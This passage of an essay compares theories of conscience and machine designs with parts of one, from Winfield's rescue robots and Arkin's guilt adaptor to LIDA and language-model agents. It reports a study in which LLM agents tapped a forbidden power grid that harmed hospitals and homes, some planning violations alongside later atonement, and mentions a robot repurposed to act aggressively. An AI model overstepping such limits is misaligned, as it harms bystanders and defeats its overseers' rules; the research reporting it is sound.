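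When habits conflict, as the nurse's do, Churchland bets that people rely on "instincts, learning, problem solving, and constraint satisfaction", as quoted in Verdict's *Thinking About the Brain* (2019). She rejects the idea that they consult a master rule. Constraint satisfaction means settling on the beliefs, feelings and options that best fit together, given how strongly each supports or opposes the others. One of Churchland's examples, quoted in a review in The Agonist (2019), is the philosopher Clark Glymour's question of whether parents could care for twenty unknown orphans while neglecting their own two babies. By utilitarian arithmetic, they should, but most parents could not. In Churchland's model, their attachment to their babies is one of the constraints on what they decide.

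The nurse's decision therefore starts from her attachments, the habits her ward rewarded, what she sees on the chart and what she expects to happen. These influences compete until she settles on one course of action. How she and her colleagues react then changes what she will find easy or painful next time.

The model would be less plausible if many people grew up without lasting attachments and still developed an ordinary conscience. Psychopaths, who tend to form shallow attachments and feel little remorse, fit it well, although a third factor could cause both traits. The last step of the model is harder to test, because Churchland doesn't claim to know how it works. She told Carroll that calling moral decisions constraint satisfaction is "not saying anything very substantive". In *The Nature of Moral Motivation* (2019), she also calls it an open question for neuroscience how so many constraints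 produce a reasonable decision.

### A constraint network for the nurse

Thagard and Verbeurgt had already given constraint satisfaction an exact form in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (1998). In their model, a person divides a set of elements, which can be beliefs, goals or possible actions, into those she accepts and those she rejects. Some pairs of elements have a positive link, which she satisfies by accepting both or rejecting both. Others have a negative link, which she satisfies by accepting one and rejecting the other. Each link has a weight that expresses its importance. The score of a division is the total weight of the links it satisfies, and the most coherent division is the one with the highest score (Metapsychology's review of Thagard's later book, *Coherence in Thought and Action*).

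The following network for the nurse illustrates the method, and all its numbers are invented. It has five elements. Three are concerns (protecting the patient, sparing her colleague, and her remorse about last year), and two are options (speaking up and keeping quiet). Four links connect them:

- Protecting the patient supports speaking up (weight 5).
- Sparing her colleague supports keeping quiet (weight 4).
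- Her remorse opposes keeping quiet (weight 3).
- Speaking up and keeping quiet oppose each other (weight 6).

Assume that she can't help having the three concerns, so all of them count as accepted. That leaves four possible divisions.

| She accepts | Patient and speaking up | Colleague and keeping quiet | Remorse against keeping quiet | One option against the other | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
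| Speaking up | 5 | 0 | 3 | 6 | **14** |
| Keeping quiet | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | **10** |
| Both | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | **9** |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | **3** |

Speaking up wins with 14 points. If she had forgotten last year's shift and felt no remorse, speaking up would still win, but only by 11 to 10.

Now suppose her colleague is in a foul mood, and the weight on sparing him rises from 4 to 6. With her remorse, she still speaks up, by 14 to 12. Without it, she keeps quiet, by 12 to 11. She was in roughly that position last year, when she was frightened and had no such memory to weigh against her fear. When the other concerns clearly favour one option, though, losing the remorse makes no observable difference.

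The example came out this way because the weights were chosen to suit it, and different weights could make her keep quiet. In *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, a reviewer of Thagard's book *Hot Thought* makes the same complaint about Thagard's own simulation of the jury that acquitted O. J. Simpson. The reviewer thinks Thagard got the verdict he wanted by increasing the influence of emotion. To test such a model fairly, researchers would have to measure the weights before predicting the decision.

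The assumption that the nurse can't help having her concerns also matters. In *Inference Plan*, Thagard and Elijah Millgram argue that people evaluate their goals as well as their actions when they decide. If the nurse could reject a concern, she could speak up, stop caring about her colleague's embarrassment and satisfy all four links, for the maximum score of 18. But she would also score 18 if she kept quiet, cared only about her colleague and rejected her concerns about the patient's safety and her own remorse. Levine's remark that a moral monster could have a perfectly consistent network applies here. Thagard deals with this by giving some elements priority, but the scoring rule doesn't determine which ones deserve it. In Churchland's model, the nurse's attachments and upbringing would determine that.

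Earlier research found that as people approach a conclusion, the considerations in its favour come to seem stronger and those against it weaker. Simon, Stenstrom and Read (2015) designed experiments to extend this finding to feelings and motivation. If the nurse begins to lean towards silence, she may start to think that the pharmacist is bound to catch the error. This two-way influence is good evidence for constraint satisfaction, because a person who added up fixed reasons would have no cause to revise them. It also makes the process look less trustworthy, since the nurse would feel more certain without having learned anything.

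Another difficulty is that the number of possible divisions doubles with every element. Five elements allow 32 divisions if none is fixed in advance, and fifty allow more than a quadrillion. Nobody knows a method that quickly finds the best division of every large network, so the brain would presumably have to settle for a good one. *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence* argues that Thagard and Verbeurgt's model also rests on conceptual confusions. At the least, a theory that people maximise coherence differs from a theory that they settle for enough of it, and the nurse might reach different decisions under each.

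### Thagard and Finn on gut feelings

Thagard thinks that many of the weights on the links come from emotion. Antonio Damasio had proposed that bodily feelings become attached to a person's options as "somatic markers" and bias her choice between them. In *Emotional Decisions*, Barnes and Thagard (1996) combined this hypothesis with the coherence theory because Damasio had no theoretical model of how people reach the decision.

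Thagard and Finn applied similar ideas to conscience in a 2011 chapter, *Conscience: What is Moral Intuition?* White (2013), in *Models of Moral Cognition*, quotes their definition of conscience as a neural process that generates "emotional intuitions". The process combines a person's perception of her body (her gut reaction) with an appraisal of the situation relative to a special set of goals.

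This combines two older theories of emotion. William James held that an emotion is the perception of changes in one's body, such as a racing heart. Appraisal theorists hold that it is a judgement about how a situation bears on one's goals. Neither seems sufficient for conscience. The nurse's stomach might churn because of something she ate, and she might judge coolly that her silence endangers a patient. If her brain binds the two, she feels sick *about keeping quiet*.

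The process starts with the chart, her goals as a nurse and signals from her body, and ends in a conscious feeling that staying silent would be wrong. She cannot observe the steps in between, which would explain why people often find a moral intuition convincing before they can give a reason for it.

If bodily feeling is essential, people who lose most of the signals from their bodies should have weaker moral intuitions. Many people with spinal cord injuries still report intense emotions. This counts against the model, but not decisively, because signals can still reach the brain through the face and the vagus nerve. A clearer counterexample would be someone who had no bodily reactions at all but was as troubled by conscience as anyone else.

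Whether a feeling counts as conscience also depends on the "special" goals. The nurse's dread of her colleague combines a churning stomach with an appraisal too, so only the goals involved can distinguish it from conscience. If her training taught her to regard deference as a duty, both feelings count as conscience. Thagard and Finn's model can explain how each feeling arises, but not which one she should trust.

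### One process or two?

Churchland and Thagard both treat reasoning and feeling as parts of a single process. The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues separate the two in their dual-process theory of moral judgement, developed in the early 2000s. Its standard example is a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people would divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, but most would refuse to push someone in front of it. Greene argues that the thought of pushing someone sets off a fast emotional reaction against it, while people who accept the killing rely on a slower process that weighs the number of lives. On this theory, deontological refusals come mainly from emotion and utilitarian choices mainly from reasoning.

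Christensen and Gomila (2026), in *Rethinking Moral Judgment*, review the evidence on both sides. Greene's team found that people took longer to accept harm than to reject it, but only in "personal" dilemmas such as the one about pushing. Patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage gave utilitarian answers and didn't treat personal dilemmas differently, which also fits the theory. People became more utilitarian after solving reasoning puzzles, while those who tend to think in pictures were more deontological. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, consider the evidence for emotional intuition strong but deny that intuition alone explains moral judgment.

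Other results fit the theory less well. When another team reanalysed Greene's data without some poorly designed dilemmas, the difference between personal and impersonal cases disappeared. In another experiment, disgust made people more deontological, but anger made them more utilitarian. Anger is not cool reasoning, so emotion can apparently push people towards either answer.

Christensen, Gomila and their colleagues had also written a new set of dilemmas that controlled for whether the harm was personal, avoidable and intended, and for who benefited. Participants rated what they would do from 1 ("I don't do it") to 7 ("I do it"). They answered faster at the ends of the scale than in the middle, whether or not the harm was personal. Another group rated how emotionally arousing each dilemma was. More arousing dilemmas drew more deontological answers, but personal dilemmas were no more arousing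 than impersonal ones. Christensen and Gomila conclude that slow answers are a sign of conflict, and that conflict makes people start to reason.

They present this as support for Churchland, who they think defends Aristotle's view that emotions can themselves be rational. Her remarks mostly support this reading. She rejects the division into a logical system and an automatic one because skilled people, such as surgeons and hockey players, act both quickly and intelligently, and they respond at once if something odd happens. An experienced nurse who says "Stop" as soon as she sees the decimal point does the same. But Churchland told Carroll that she tends to avoid the label "virtue ethics", the usual name for Aristotle's approach, because the philosophers who use it take no interest in the brain.

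The new dilemmas undermine the argument from response times, but they don't show that there is only one process, because two processes would also produce a fast answer when they agreed and a slow one when they didn't. The experiment didn't measure attachment or reward, so its results don't test Churchland's claims about them. The evidence from brain damage fits either theory. Lowering a single weight in the nurse's network could represent a patient whose emotions are dulled, without adding a second system.

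### White: opening and closing to a situation

White's ACTWith model keeps thought and feeling apart but has people pass through both. The name stands for "as-if" and "coming to terms with". A person feels "as if" when she feels out a situation, her own or somebody else's, from the inside. She comes to terms with it when she works out what it is and what it means. White (2010) explains in *Understanding and Augmenting Human Morality* that she can be open or closed in each respect. He derives closing from disgust and opening from mirroring, the tendency to reproduce another person's feelings and actions in oneself.

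The two settings combine to give four modes. White introduces each mode by describing somebody who is habitually stuck in it, then arranges the modes in a cycle.

| Step | "As-if" feeling | "Coming to terms" | A person stuck at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | Closed | Sympathises, but understands others only in her own terms |
| 2 | Open | Open | Feels what others feel and learns how they see it: a saint |
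| 3 | Closed | Open | Wants an explanation, but cannot feel what it is like |
| 4 | Closed | Closed | Neither feels nor wants to know: a psychopath |

In White's example, a man walking down an icy street comes across another man sitting over a steaming manhole cover. The second man is ill and dressed in rags, with bloody feet, and the steam that keeps him warm is freezing in his beard. The passer-by may have to overcome disgust before he can open up to him. He begins by feeling the man's situation in the light of his own experience of cold. Then he learns how the man sees it, by talking to him or watching him carefully. As this sinks in, the passer-by notices how their situations differ, and this changes what he thought he knew. Finally he closes. He may give the man some money and walk on, or he may reflect and open up again to understand more.

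A passer-by who closes at the first sight of the man goes through the same cycle, but he opens up to his own past or future instead. White imagines him reliving a trip to Disney World or looking forward to a meal with his mistress. Strictly speaking, White says, nobody is without a conscience. Some people fail to open up when they should, and if they fail often enough, it becomes their character. So White is less interested in what a person should do in a given situation than in who she will become by opening or closing to one situation after another.

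The last step is easy to misunderstand because White associates it with the psychopath, although everyone has to go through it to act. The nurse can't speak up while she is still absorbing how everyone feels. Closing is a problem only if she hasn't first opened up to those feelings. White's portrait of the psychopath is also questionable, because a manipulative person has to take a close interest in what his victims think, and that sounds more like White's third mode.

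Openness doesn't settle what to do, either. If the nurse opens up fully to her tired colleague and hardly at all to the patient under the blanket, she will keep quiet out of sympathy. Similarly, Huckleberry Finn opened up to the man who owned Jim's children. White could answer that both should have opened up to everyone involved, but his model has no step where a person checks whom she has left out.

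ACTWith has little experimental support. White's 2010 paper reports no experiments. He relies on general findings about disgust and mirroring, introspection, and familiar moral examples. He accepts that such models still need testing against human experience. Some neuroscientists have since begun to doubt that mirroring explains as much about empathy as early enthusiasts hoped.

White's cycle puts feeling before understanding, an order that could be tested. But the nurse might read the figures in an incident report, understand exactly what happened, and feel sick only that evening. White could say that she closed and then opened up again, which his model allows at any time. Until he specifies when a cycle begins, almost any sequence of feeling and understanding will fit the model.

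### Past, present and planned acts

All three models handle the nurse's present choice most easily. They differ more over last year's silence.

In Churchland's model, the past shapes a person mainly by changing what she finds rewarding, which could happen even if she forgot the event. Churchland once met a patient named Boswell, who had lost nearly all memory of his own life. When she asked whether he had ever been married, he answered, "It's hard to say." Yet he shook her hand, asked where she was from and chatted about the weather, and for the first few minutes nobody would have noticed anything wrong. His social habits had survived without the memories. In the same way, last year's misery could make silence feel wrong to the nurse without her knowing why. But then she would have learned a lesson without accusing herself of anything, because reward learning alone wouldn't let her know what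 she did. Churchland explains planning better, because she thinks the expanded frontal cortex lets people foresee the consequences of what they intend to do.

Thagard and Finn can treat all three cases alike, because the nurse can appraise a remembered silence, a present one or an imagined one, and her stomach may turn each time. This fits the network model's claim that backward-looking and forward-looking conscience use the same mechanisms. A constraint network can also represent a past act, if verdicts replace options. "I was to blame" would then compete with "somebody else should have caught it". The second verdict may fit better with her wish to think well of herself, so the network could settle on it even when working perfectly.

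White treats a person's own past and future as further situations to which she can open or close. He says that somebody may be fully open to her own situations and indifferent to everyone else's, like the man who thinks about Disney World. Remorse is harder to place in this scheme. White rewrites Kant's moral law as a warning not to make oneself an object of self-disgust, which suggests that the nurse's remorse is disgust at what she did. But in his model disgust causes people to close. That could explain why she would avoid thinking about last year, but not why the memory keeps coming back or makes her want to apologise. Darwin's account of a lasting social instinct explains these better.

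### Models of conscience or of deciding in general?

A critic can accept all this and still object that it isn't specific to conscience. Times Higher Education's *Braintrust*, a review of an earlier book by Churchland, describes constraint satisfaction as the key process in solving moral "(and most other) problems". Churchland likewise writes in The Montreal Review's *What neuroscience tells us about morality* that solving social problems is probably an instance of solving problems in general.

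Christensen and Gomila illustrate their view with an experiment on choosing snacks, although that choice doesn't involve conscience. People remembering seven digits tended to choose chocolate cake, while those remembering two chose fruit salad. A dual-process theorist would say that remembering the longer number occupied people's reasoning, so they chose by feeling. Christensen and Gomila suggest that the harder task used more glucose, which led people to seek sugar. This is doubtful, because remembering a few extra digits hardly changes how much energy the brain uses.

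Defenders of the network model can answer part of the objection, since they should expect the same process to occur in choices about food. They can reply, as Aquinas did about the parts of prudence, that what matters is how a person uses it. On this view, a decision belongs to conscience when the person is judging her own act by moral standards she accepts.

But a decision of conscience, unlike an ordinary one, can leave a person feeling guilty. If the nurse speaks up, the link between sparing her colleague and keeping quiet remains unsatisfied, and she may be sorry that she embarrassed him. If she keeps quiet, the link between protecting the patient and speaking up remains unsatisfied, and she will feel guilty. The scoring rule counts both only as lost points. To represent the difference, a modeller would have to mark some links as standards she holds herself to, and then explain why breaking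 one of those feels wrong when losing the same number of points elsewhere feels only regrettable.

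## Machines built with parts of a conscience

A modeller can leave that feeling unexplained and still have a useful model, but engineers who want a machine to assess its own acts have to build a mechanism for doing so. Most have started with a single part of conscience. Some have given robots a kind of imagination, some a number that represents guilt, and some a record of their own past. A few designs are meant to combine the parts, including White's ACTWith, which he also proposed as an architecture for machines. Whether any such machine would have a conscience is a separate question.

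### Imagination: simulating an act before doing it

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot something like Dewey's dramatic rehearsal. Before it moves, the robot runs a "consequence engine", a simulation of itself and its surroundings, to predict where each possible move would lead.

In an example, a robot and a human are both heading for a hole in the ground. The engine scores the danger of each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

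| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the move that is least dangerous for the human. Here it goes right and bumps into her, because she would fall into the hole if it made any other move. The rule resembles the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction, as the nurse did by staying silent last year.

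In the tests, a second robot stood in for the human and headed straight for a virtual hole that it could not detect. Every half-second, the first robot's engine simulated about thirty possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead. The robot relied on a laptop to run the simulation and an external tracking system to supply the robots' positions. In every run, the first robot left its route, moved into the second robot's path, diverted it from the hole and then continued to its own goal.

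The team then added a third robot to represent a second human in danger, at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, the first robot saved one human in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14. In a blog post, Winfield (2014) explains that the robot clearly had time to save one of them. In the failed runs, it set off towards one, detected the danger to the other, changed direction and reached neither. The successes depended partly on luck, because no two runs started in exactly the same way and the engine sometimes detected one danger slightly before the other.

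Winfield and his colleagues had given the robot no rule for choosing between two people, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule. But even without an ethical theory, the robot could have done better by sticking to its first choice. It made a new decision twice a second, and nothing in its controller committed it to the previous one. In Nietzsche's terms, it had no "memory of the will". A reader of the blog pointed out that Asimov had suggested a remedy in his novel *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot that faces an exact tie chooses at random and then doesn't reconsider.

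Later versions were easier to check and somewhat more capable. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes how researchers replaced the danger scores with logical comparisons of how bad each outcome was and who would suffer it, so that they could formally verify the robot's choices. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) applied the idea to humanoid robots, which could also take spoken orders. In four experiments, the robot protected a stand-in for a human in simple situations. The problem of changing course partly remained. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), if the world changed while this robot was pursuing a new goal, its engine could create another goal that took priority.

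Vanderelst and Winfield put the ethics into a separate layer that checks each plan before the robot carries it out. They think people probably make ethical decisions with the same mental machinery as other decisions, but they prefer a separate layer because engineers can test it on its own. This is sensible for safety, but it gives the robot the kind of special organ that people lack, according to the network model. We would therefore learn little about human conscience from even a very successful robot of this kind.

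Foresight can also serve bad ends. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) describes a robot that helped a human stand-in choose between two buttons, only one of which earned a reward. The robot predicted which button she was heading for and waved its arms if that was the wrong one. The researchers then easily modified the robot to use the same predictions to compete with her or act aggressively. Its behaviour changed because it scored the predicted outcomes differently, and the ability to predict outcomes could not determine how to score them.

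### Feeling: guilt that takes weapons away

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted a way to restrain armed robots after a mistake. He had already designed an "ethical governor", which blocks or alters any use of lethal force that would break the laws of war or the robot's rules of engagement. But the governor relies on estimates, so an attack it permits may kill more civilians than predicted.

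In 2009, Arkin and Patrick Ulam added an "ethical adaptor" for such cases. If an attack does more harm to civilians and their property than the system had estimated, the system adds the excess to a running total called guilt. As the total passes successive thresholds, the robot loses the use of its weapons, beginning with the most destructive. At the maximum, it can no longer use lethal force. The total cannot fall during a mission, although people can reset it afterwards. Arkin and Ulam tried the adaptor only in simulation.

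This reproduces one useful effect of guilt, since someone who has just done serious harm ought to be more careful. It leaves out the wish to make amends, which most distinguishes guilt from caution. It also makes guilt depend on surprise. If the robot correctly predicted that an attack would kill three civilians and the governor permitted it, their deaths would add nothing to the total. A human soldier might be haunted by those deaths because he had known they would happen.

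After working on weapons, Arkin and his colleagues proposed robots with models of moral emotions to help caregivers understand people with Parkinson's disease, whose facial expressions can become hard to read.

### "Mechanical Conscience" and its mathematics

In *Mechanical Conscience*, Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026) offer a general mathematical scheme rather than a design for one kind of robot. They worry about machines whose individual decisions all look acceptable but whose small deviations add up, over time or because several machines act at once.

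An engineer first lists the norms that matter, such as safety and privacy. For each norm *i*, a function φᵢ gives a number at every step. If the number is zero or more, the machine satisfies the norm. If it is negative, the machine violates the norm by that amount. Each norm also has a weight αᵢ for its importance. The deviation score Ψ is the weighted sum of the violations:

Ψ = Σ αᵢ · max(0, −φᵢ)

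The expression max(0, −φᵢ) is the size of the violation, or zero if there isn't one. As long as every weight is positive, Ψ is zero only when the machine satisfies all the norms. Batzorig and colleagues also define a "conscience score", the weighted sum of the φᵢ, which lets good performance on one norm make up for violating another. Suppose both weights are 1, and a machine does very well on privacy (+3) but violates safety (−1). Its conscience score is 2, but its deviation score is still 1 because that score counts only violations.

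The scheme works as a filter between a machine's controller and its motors. The controller proposes an action, and the filter adjusts it to reduce the deviation, Ψ, while staying close to the proposal. It minimises the squared distance from the proposal plus η times Ψ, where η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the controller of a drug pump proposes 10 units where the norm allows 8, and each unit above 8 counts as one point of deviation. If η is 2, the filter outputs 9 units, which is still above the limit. It outputs 8 only if η is at least 4. So unless the engineer chooses a high enough η, the filter can allow a smaller violation of a norm that nobody meant to be negotiable.

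To plan several steps ahead, the machine maximises an objective that trades the reward R for doing its task against the deviation:

J = expected value of Σ γᵏ (Rₖ − β Ψₖ), from step k = 0 to the planning horizon

Here β is the "conscience strength", and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that gives later steps less weight. "Mechanical guilt" is the discounted sum of the deviations alone. With Dₜ for the deviation at step *t*, it is:

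G = Σ γᵗ Dₜ, from step t = 0 to the last step T

In a three-step example with invented numbers, a hospital robot delivers medicines under two norms: keeping a safe distance from people (weight 3) and keeping patients' records out of sight (weight 1). The discount factor is 0.9. On the fast route, the robot earns a reward of 5 at every step.

| Step | Safety φ | Privacy φ | Deviation | Discount | Added to guilt |
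|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | +2 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0.9 | 2.70 |
| 2 | +1 | −2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0.81 | 1.62 |

The guilt comes to 4.32. If β is 1, the objective for this route is 5 + 0.9 × (5 − 3) + 0.81 × (5 − 2) = 9.23. A slower route gives a reward of only 3 at each step but violates nothing, so its guilt is zero and its objective is 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 8.13. The robot therefore takes the fast route. If β is 2, the objective for the fast route falls to 5 + 0.9 × (5 − 6) + 0.81 × (5 − 4) = 4.91, and the robot takes the slow one. It switches when β is about 1.25. Batzorig and colleagues prove that raising β never increases the expected guilt of the best plan.

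They also add a penalty for acts that the machine cannot confidently classify as acceptable or unacceptable, which makes it more cautious in doubtful cases. Kant demanded a stricter version of the same caution in his lectures.

They tested the scheme on four simulated robots that crossed a shared space to reach separate goals. Without it, pairs of robots came too close in 18.7% of time steps. A filter that applied only the norms for each robot's own behaviour reduced this only slightly, to 17.9%. When the filter also covered the distance between each pair, the rate fell to 3.1%, and adding a penalty for group deadlock cut it to 2.4%. The robots then completed 91.5% of their tasks, down from 96.4%, and their average guilt fell to 13% of its original level. The paper does not compare the scheme with rival safety methods, and it assumes that engineers can write down the norms in advance.

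"Mechanical guilt" is odd as a model of guilt because its discounting gives the oldest offences the most weight. Discounting makes more sense for planning, where the near future is easier to predict, than for a record of the past. With the discount factor γ at 0.9, a deviation of 3 adds 3 to the guilt if it happens at step 0 but only about 0.015 at step 50. A machine that had been running for a while would gather almost no guilt for new offences. Setting γ to 1 avoids this.

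The sum also can't go down, because no deviation is negative, so a machine can't reduce its guilt by repairing the harm. Batzorig and colleagues say that lasting trust between people and machines, which they call "resonant dependability", requires expected guilt to approach zero over time. Their formula makes this impossible for a machine that has deviated even once.

Finally, past guilt has no effect on what the machine does next. The filter depends on the present deviation and the objective on future ones, so two robots in the same situation make the same choice even if one has a terrible record. Batzorig and colleagues intend total guilt as a signal that human overseers can check. That could be very useful to the overseers, but a person with a conscience is moved by its judgement, and Arkin and Ulam's cruder adaptor comes closer to this.

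### Memory: machines that keep track of themselves

A running total of guilt is a poor substitute for memory. If the nurse knew only that she had 4.32 units of guilt, she would not know whom to apologise to or what to do differently.

The Italian roboticist Antonio Chella has proposed giving robots an "autobiographical self". The phrase comes from Antonio Damasio, who used it for the sense of self that people build from memories of their past and expectations of their future. Such a robot would connect its records of separate events as things it had done, and could use them to decide what to do next. An ordinary log might record that somebody received the wrong dose at 3.15, whereas this robot would also represent itself as the one who gave it. Backward-looking conscience requires at least the ability to represent oneself as the one who acted, but Chella's proposal is mainly about self-awareness,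 which doesn't require judging oneself.

The French computer scientist Jacques Pitrat spent decades on a working program, CAIA, whose name stands for an artificial researcher in artificial intelligence. CAIA solved mathematical puzzles and wrote much of its own code. As it worked, it also recorded its steps and the reasons for them, so that it could find where it had wasted effort. Pitrat thought a program could observe itself far more thoroughly than a person can, because most human thinking is hidden from the thinker. He called his 2009 book *Artificial Beings: The Conscience of a Conscious Machine*.

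A program with a complete record of this kind could look up how carefully it had considered a decision. But CAIA mostly assessed how well it had solved a problem, not whether it had treated anybody badly. Programs built on language models now routinely keep records of their own steps too, usually for the same purpose.

### Joint working: LIDA and VirtuosA

Two older designs combine most of the parts of a conscience. *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (Wallach, Franklin and Allen, 2010) describes how LIDA, a computer model of human thinking, could make moral decisions with the same mechanisms it uses for any other decision. This design applies the network model's first claim to a machine.

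LIDA works in cycles that take about a third of a second each and partly overlap. In each cycle, the agent's perceptions call up related memories and the feelings attached to them, which the model represents as positive or negative values of varying strength. Parts of the resulting picture compete for attention, and a strong feeling helps a memory to win. The system then broadcasts the winner to all its other parts and selects an action. If the nurse worked like this, her remorse would make last year's patient more likely to come to mind when she saw today's chart.

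Harder decisions take many cycles. Wallach and colleagues imagine someone tempted to copy Photoshop, an expensive program, from work to a home computer. One process proposes copying it, which starts a timer. Another raises the objection that this would be stealing, which stops the timer. A third adds the argument that the employer would benefit, and the timer starts again. If it runs out before another objection arrives, the agent will normally copy the program.

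Such an argument could go on for ever, so LIDA has ways to end it. Each proposal or objection gets weaker every time it wins attention, and each restart of the timer allows less time. Winfield's robot could have benefited from something similar. But the agent may act before it has answered a good objection, and Wallach and colleagues accept that time pressure can lead to an inadequate decision. After enough repetitions, the rule against copying can also become automatic. It acquires links to negative feelings and stops the proposal from coming up at all.

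LIDA's design also includes imagination. For example, an architect who wants to save as many trees as possible can try out floor plans in her mind before anyone cuts down a tree. After the agent acts, another process compares the result with what it predicted, and the agent learns from any difference. This is weaker than remorse, because if the copying goes exactly as planned, the agent learns nothing unless it also predicted the moral outcome.

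Only parts of LIDA were running when Wallach and colleagues described it. An earlier program, IDA, had found new postings for sailors in the US Navy, but this work didn't test conscience. Wallach and colleagues call LIDA "morally neutral" because an agent built this way might follow strong impulses without considering anybody else. LIDA therefore makes it plausible that general-purpose parts could produce moral decisions, but it doesn't show that the decisions would be good.

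*The Anatomy of moral agency* (Crook and Corneli, 2021) concentrates on how a machine might acquire good habits. Its design, VirtuosA, draws on the Christian philosopher Dallas Willard, who divided the self into choice, thought, feeling, body, social context and a soul that integrates the rest. VirtuosA has seven components that share a working memory, including ones for reasoning, social attachment, immediate emotion and long-term reward. Each component has a weight that determines how strongly its suggestions compete for attention, and the weight changes slowly as those suggestions lead to action. The robot is weak-willed if the "executive centre", which holds its values, has a low weight.

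Crook and Corneli work through an example on a small simulated building site. A robot earns rewards by delivering supplies. By trial and error, it learns that it can earn them faster by ramming a second robot and taking its supplies, and this becomes a habit. A mentor robot, which a person may be controlling, then repairs the disabled robot and gives it new supplies. The first robot has already learned to stay near the mentor and copy it, so it gradually starts helping instead of stealing.

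They reported no experiment, so it is unclear how reliably this would work. The example still illustrates learning standards from others well, including the dangers of doing so. A mentor who never questioned senior staff would presumably teach that habit just as effectively. The example also shows how a machine could improve without any backward-looking conscience. The robot's plans for mugging fade as the new habit grows, but it never judges that the mugging was wrong or apologises to the robot it used to rob.

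### Language models: guilt before and after the act

Work on language models made it much easier to give a machine some knowledge of ordinary moral standards. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games named after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience in the Disney film. They labelled the moral quality of the actions players could take. They also gave a game-playing program an "artificial conscience", a separate language model trained on people's everyday moral judgements. Whenever this model rated an action as wrong, the program became less likely to choose it. The program behaved better and still made about as much progress in the games. But this conscience judged only one action at a time, and a bad act had no effect on how the program behaved afterwards.

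In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) tried adding guilt. They put four copies of the same language model into a simulated 13-turn survival game. Each agent loses one unit of power per turn and shuts down if it runs out. It can draw on a small shared battery or tap a forbidden power grid for 10 units at a time. The agents are told that the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and that using it directly harms people. In the version where power is scarce, all four agents can survive if they share the battery equally. In the two easier versions, they start with enough power to survive without taking any.

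The researchers compared 11 models, all from 2024 or early 2025, in 570 runs. The results varied widely between models. In the scarce version, agents using Claude 3.5 Haiku tapped the grid only 0.1 times per run on average, but just 45% of them survived, because they didn't share the battery well. Agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash tapped it 36 times per run. They still tapped it almost 25 times when they started with plenty of power, so the need to survive can't fully explain the tapping.

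Mohammadi and Yavari then gave simulated guilt to two of the worst-behaved models. Each time an agent tapped the grid, a number labelled "cortisol" jumped to its maximum of 10, then fell by one per turn. While it was high, the agent's next instructions included a message that it felt strong guilt and an impulse to put things right. A second number, for satisfaction, rose when agents shared power or gathered at a discussion table. In one version, the agent also kept a written memory of each violation and the guilt that followed. For comparison, other agents simply read in their instructions before the game that they would feel guilty if they tapped the grid.

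| Average violations per run | Gemini 2.0 Flash, scarce | Qwen 2.5 72B, scarce | Gemini 2.0 Flash, plentiful | Qwen 2.5 72B, plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guilt | 36.0 | 31.3 | 24.7 | 19.7 |
| Told about guilt in advance | 8.5 | 20.8 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Guilt and satisfaction after acts | 8.2 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| The same, with memory | 5.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.9 |

Violations fell from 69% of turns to 15%, a drop of 54 percentage points that the paper reports as a 54% reduction. Guilt accounted for most of the drop. With satisfaction alone, Gemini's agents still tapped the grid 33.1 times per run in the scarce version, and Qwen's 20.3 times.

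Some of the agents that knew about the guilt in advance planned the violation and the atonement together. One wrote that it would tap the grid despite the guilt, then go to the discussion table and try to relieve the guilt by giving power to another agent. Mohammadi and Yavari call this "transactional morality", or "sin now, atone later". They argue that guilt works better if it arrives only after the act, so that the agent can't include it in the plan.

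The numbers support this less clearly than the quotations do. Under scarcity, advance warning was much less effective than guilt after the act for Qwen, but almost as effective for Gemini. When power was plentiful, agents with advance warning committed fewer violations than those that felt guilt afterwards but had no memory. People also foresee guilt, as Darwin recognised. The agents seem to have gone wrong in treating guilt as an acceptable consequence of harming someone, and so no longer as a reason not to.

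Guilt that comes only after an offence can't prevent an agent's first one. Qwen's agents with memory averaged 3.9 violations in the scarce version, or about one each. The agents also tended to make amends to the wrong people. In the published excerpts, guilty agents apologised to one another and offered one another power, but gave nothing back to the people in the hospitals who had lost electricity.

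Some developers now write down how a model should act when its judgement conflicts with its instructions. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models allows Claude to act as a conscientious objector. Claude may raise concerns, propose an alternative, or refuse a task it judges sufficiently unethical, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It may not resist through deception, sabotage, or attempts to escape shutdown or retraining. A nurse under similar terms could refuse to give a drug and say why, but she couldn't secretly alter the chart.

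Anthropic's main reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could end up with mistaken values without detecting them. This is the old problem of the erroneous conscience. Anthropic's answer is to let the model refuse, but make sure people can still correct it.

### Which parts each system has

The table lists what each design includes and, in the last column, how far its makers took it.

| System | Memory of its own acts | Imagination | Moral judgement | Feeling | Status |
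|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue robots | None | Simulates each possible move | Fixed scores and rules | None | Tested on robots |
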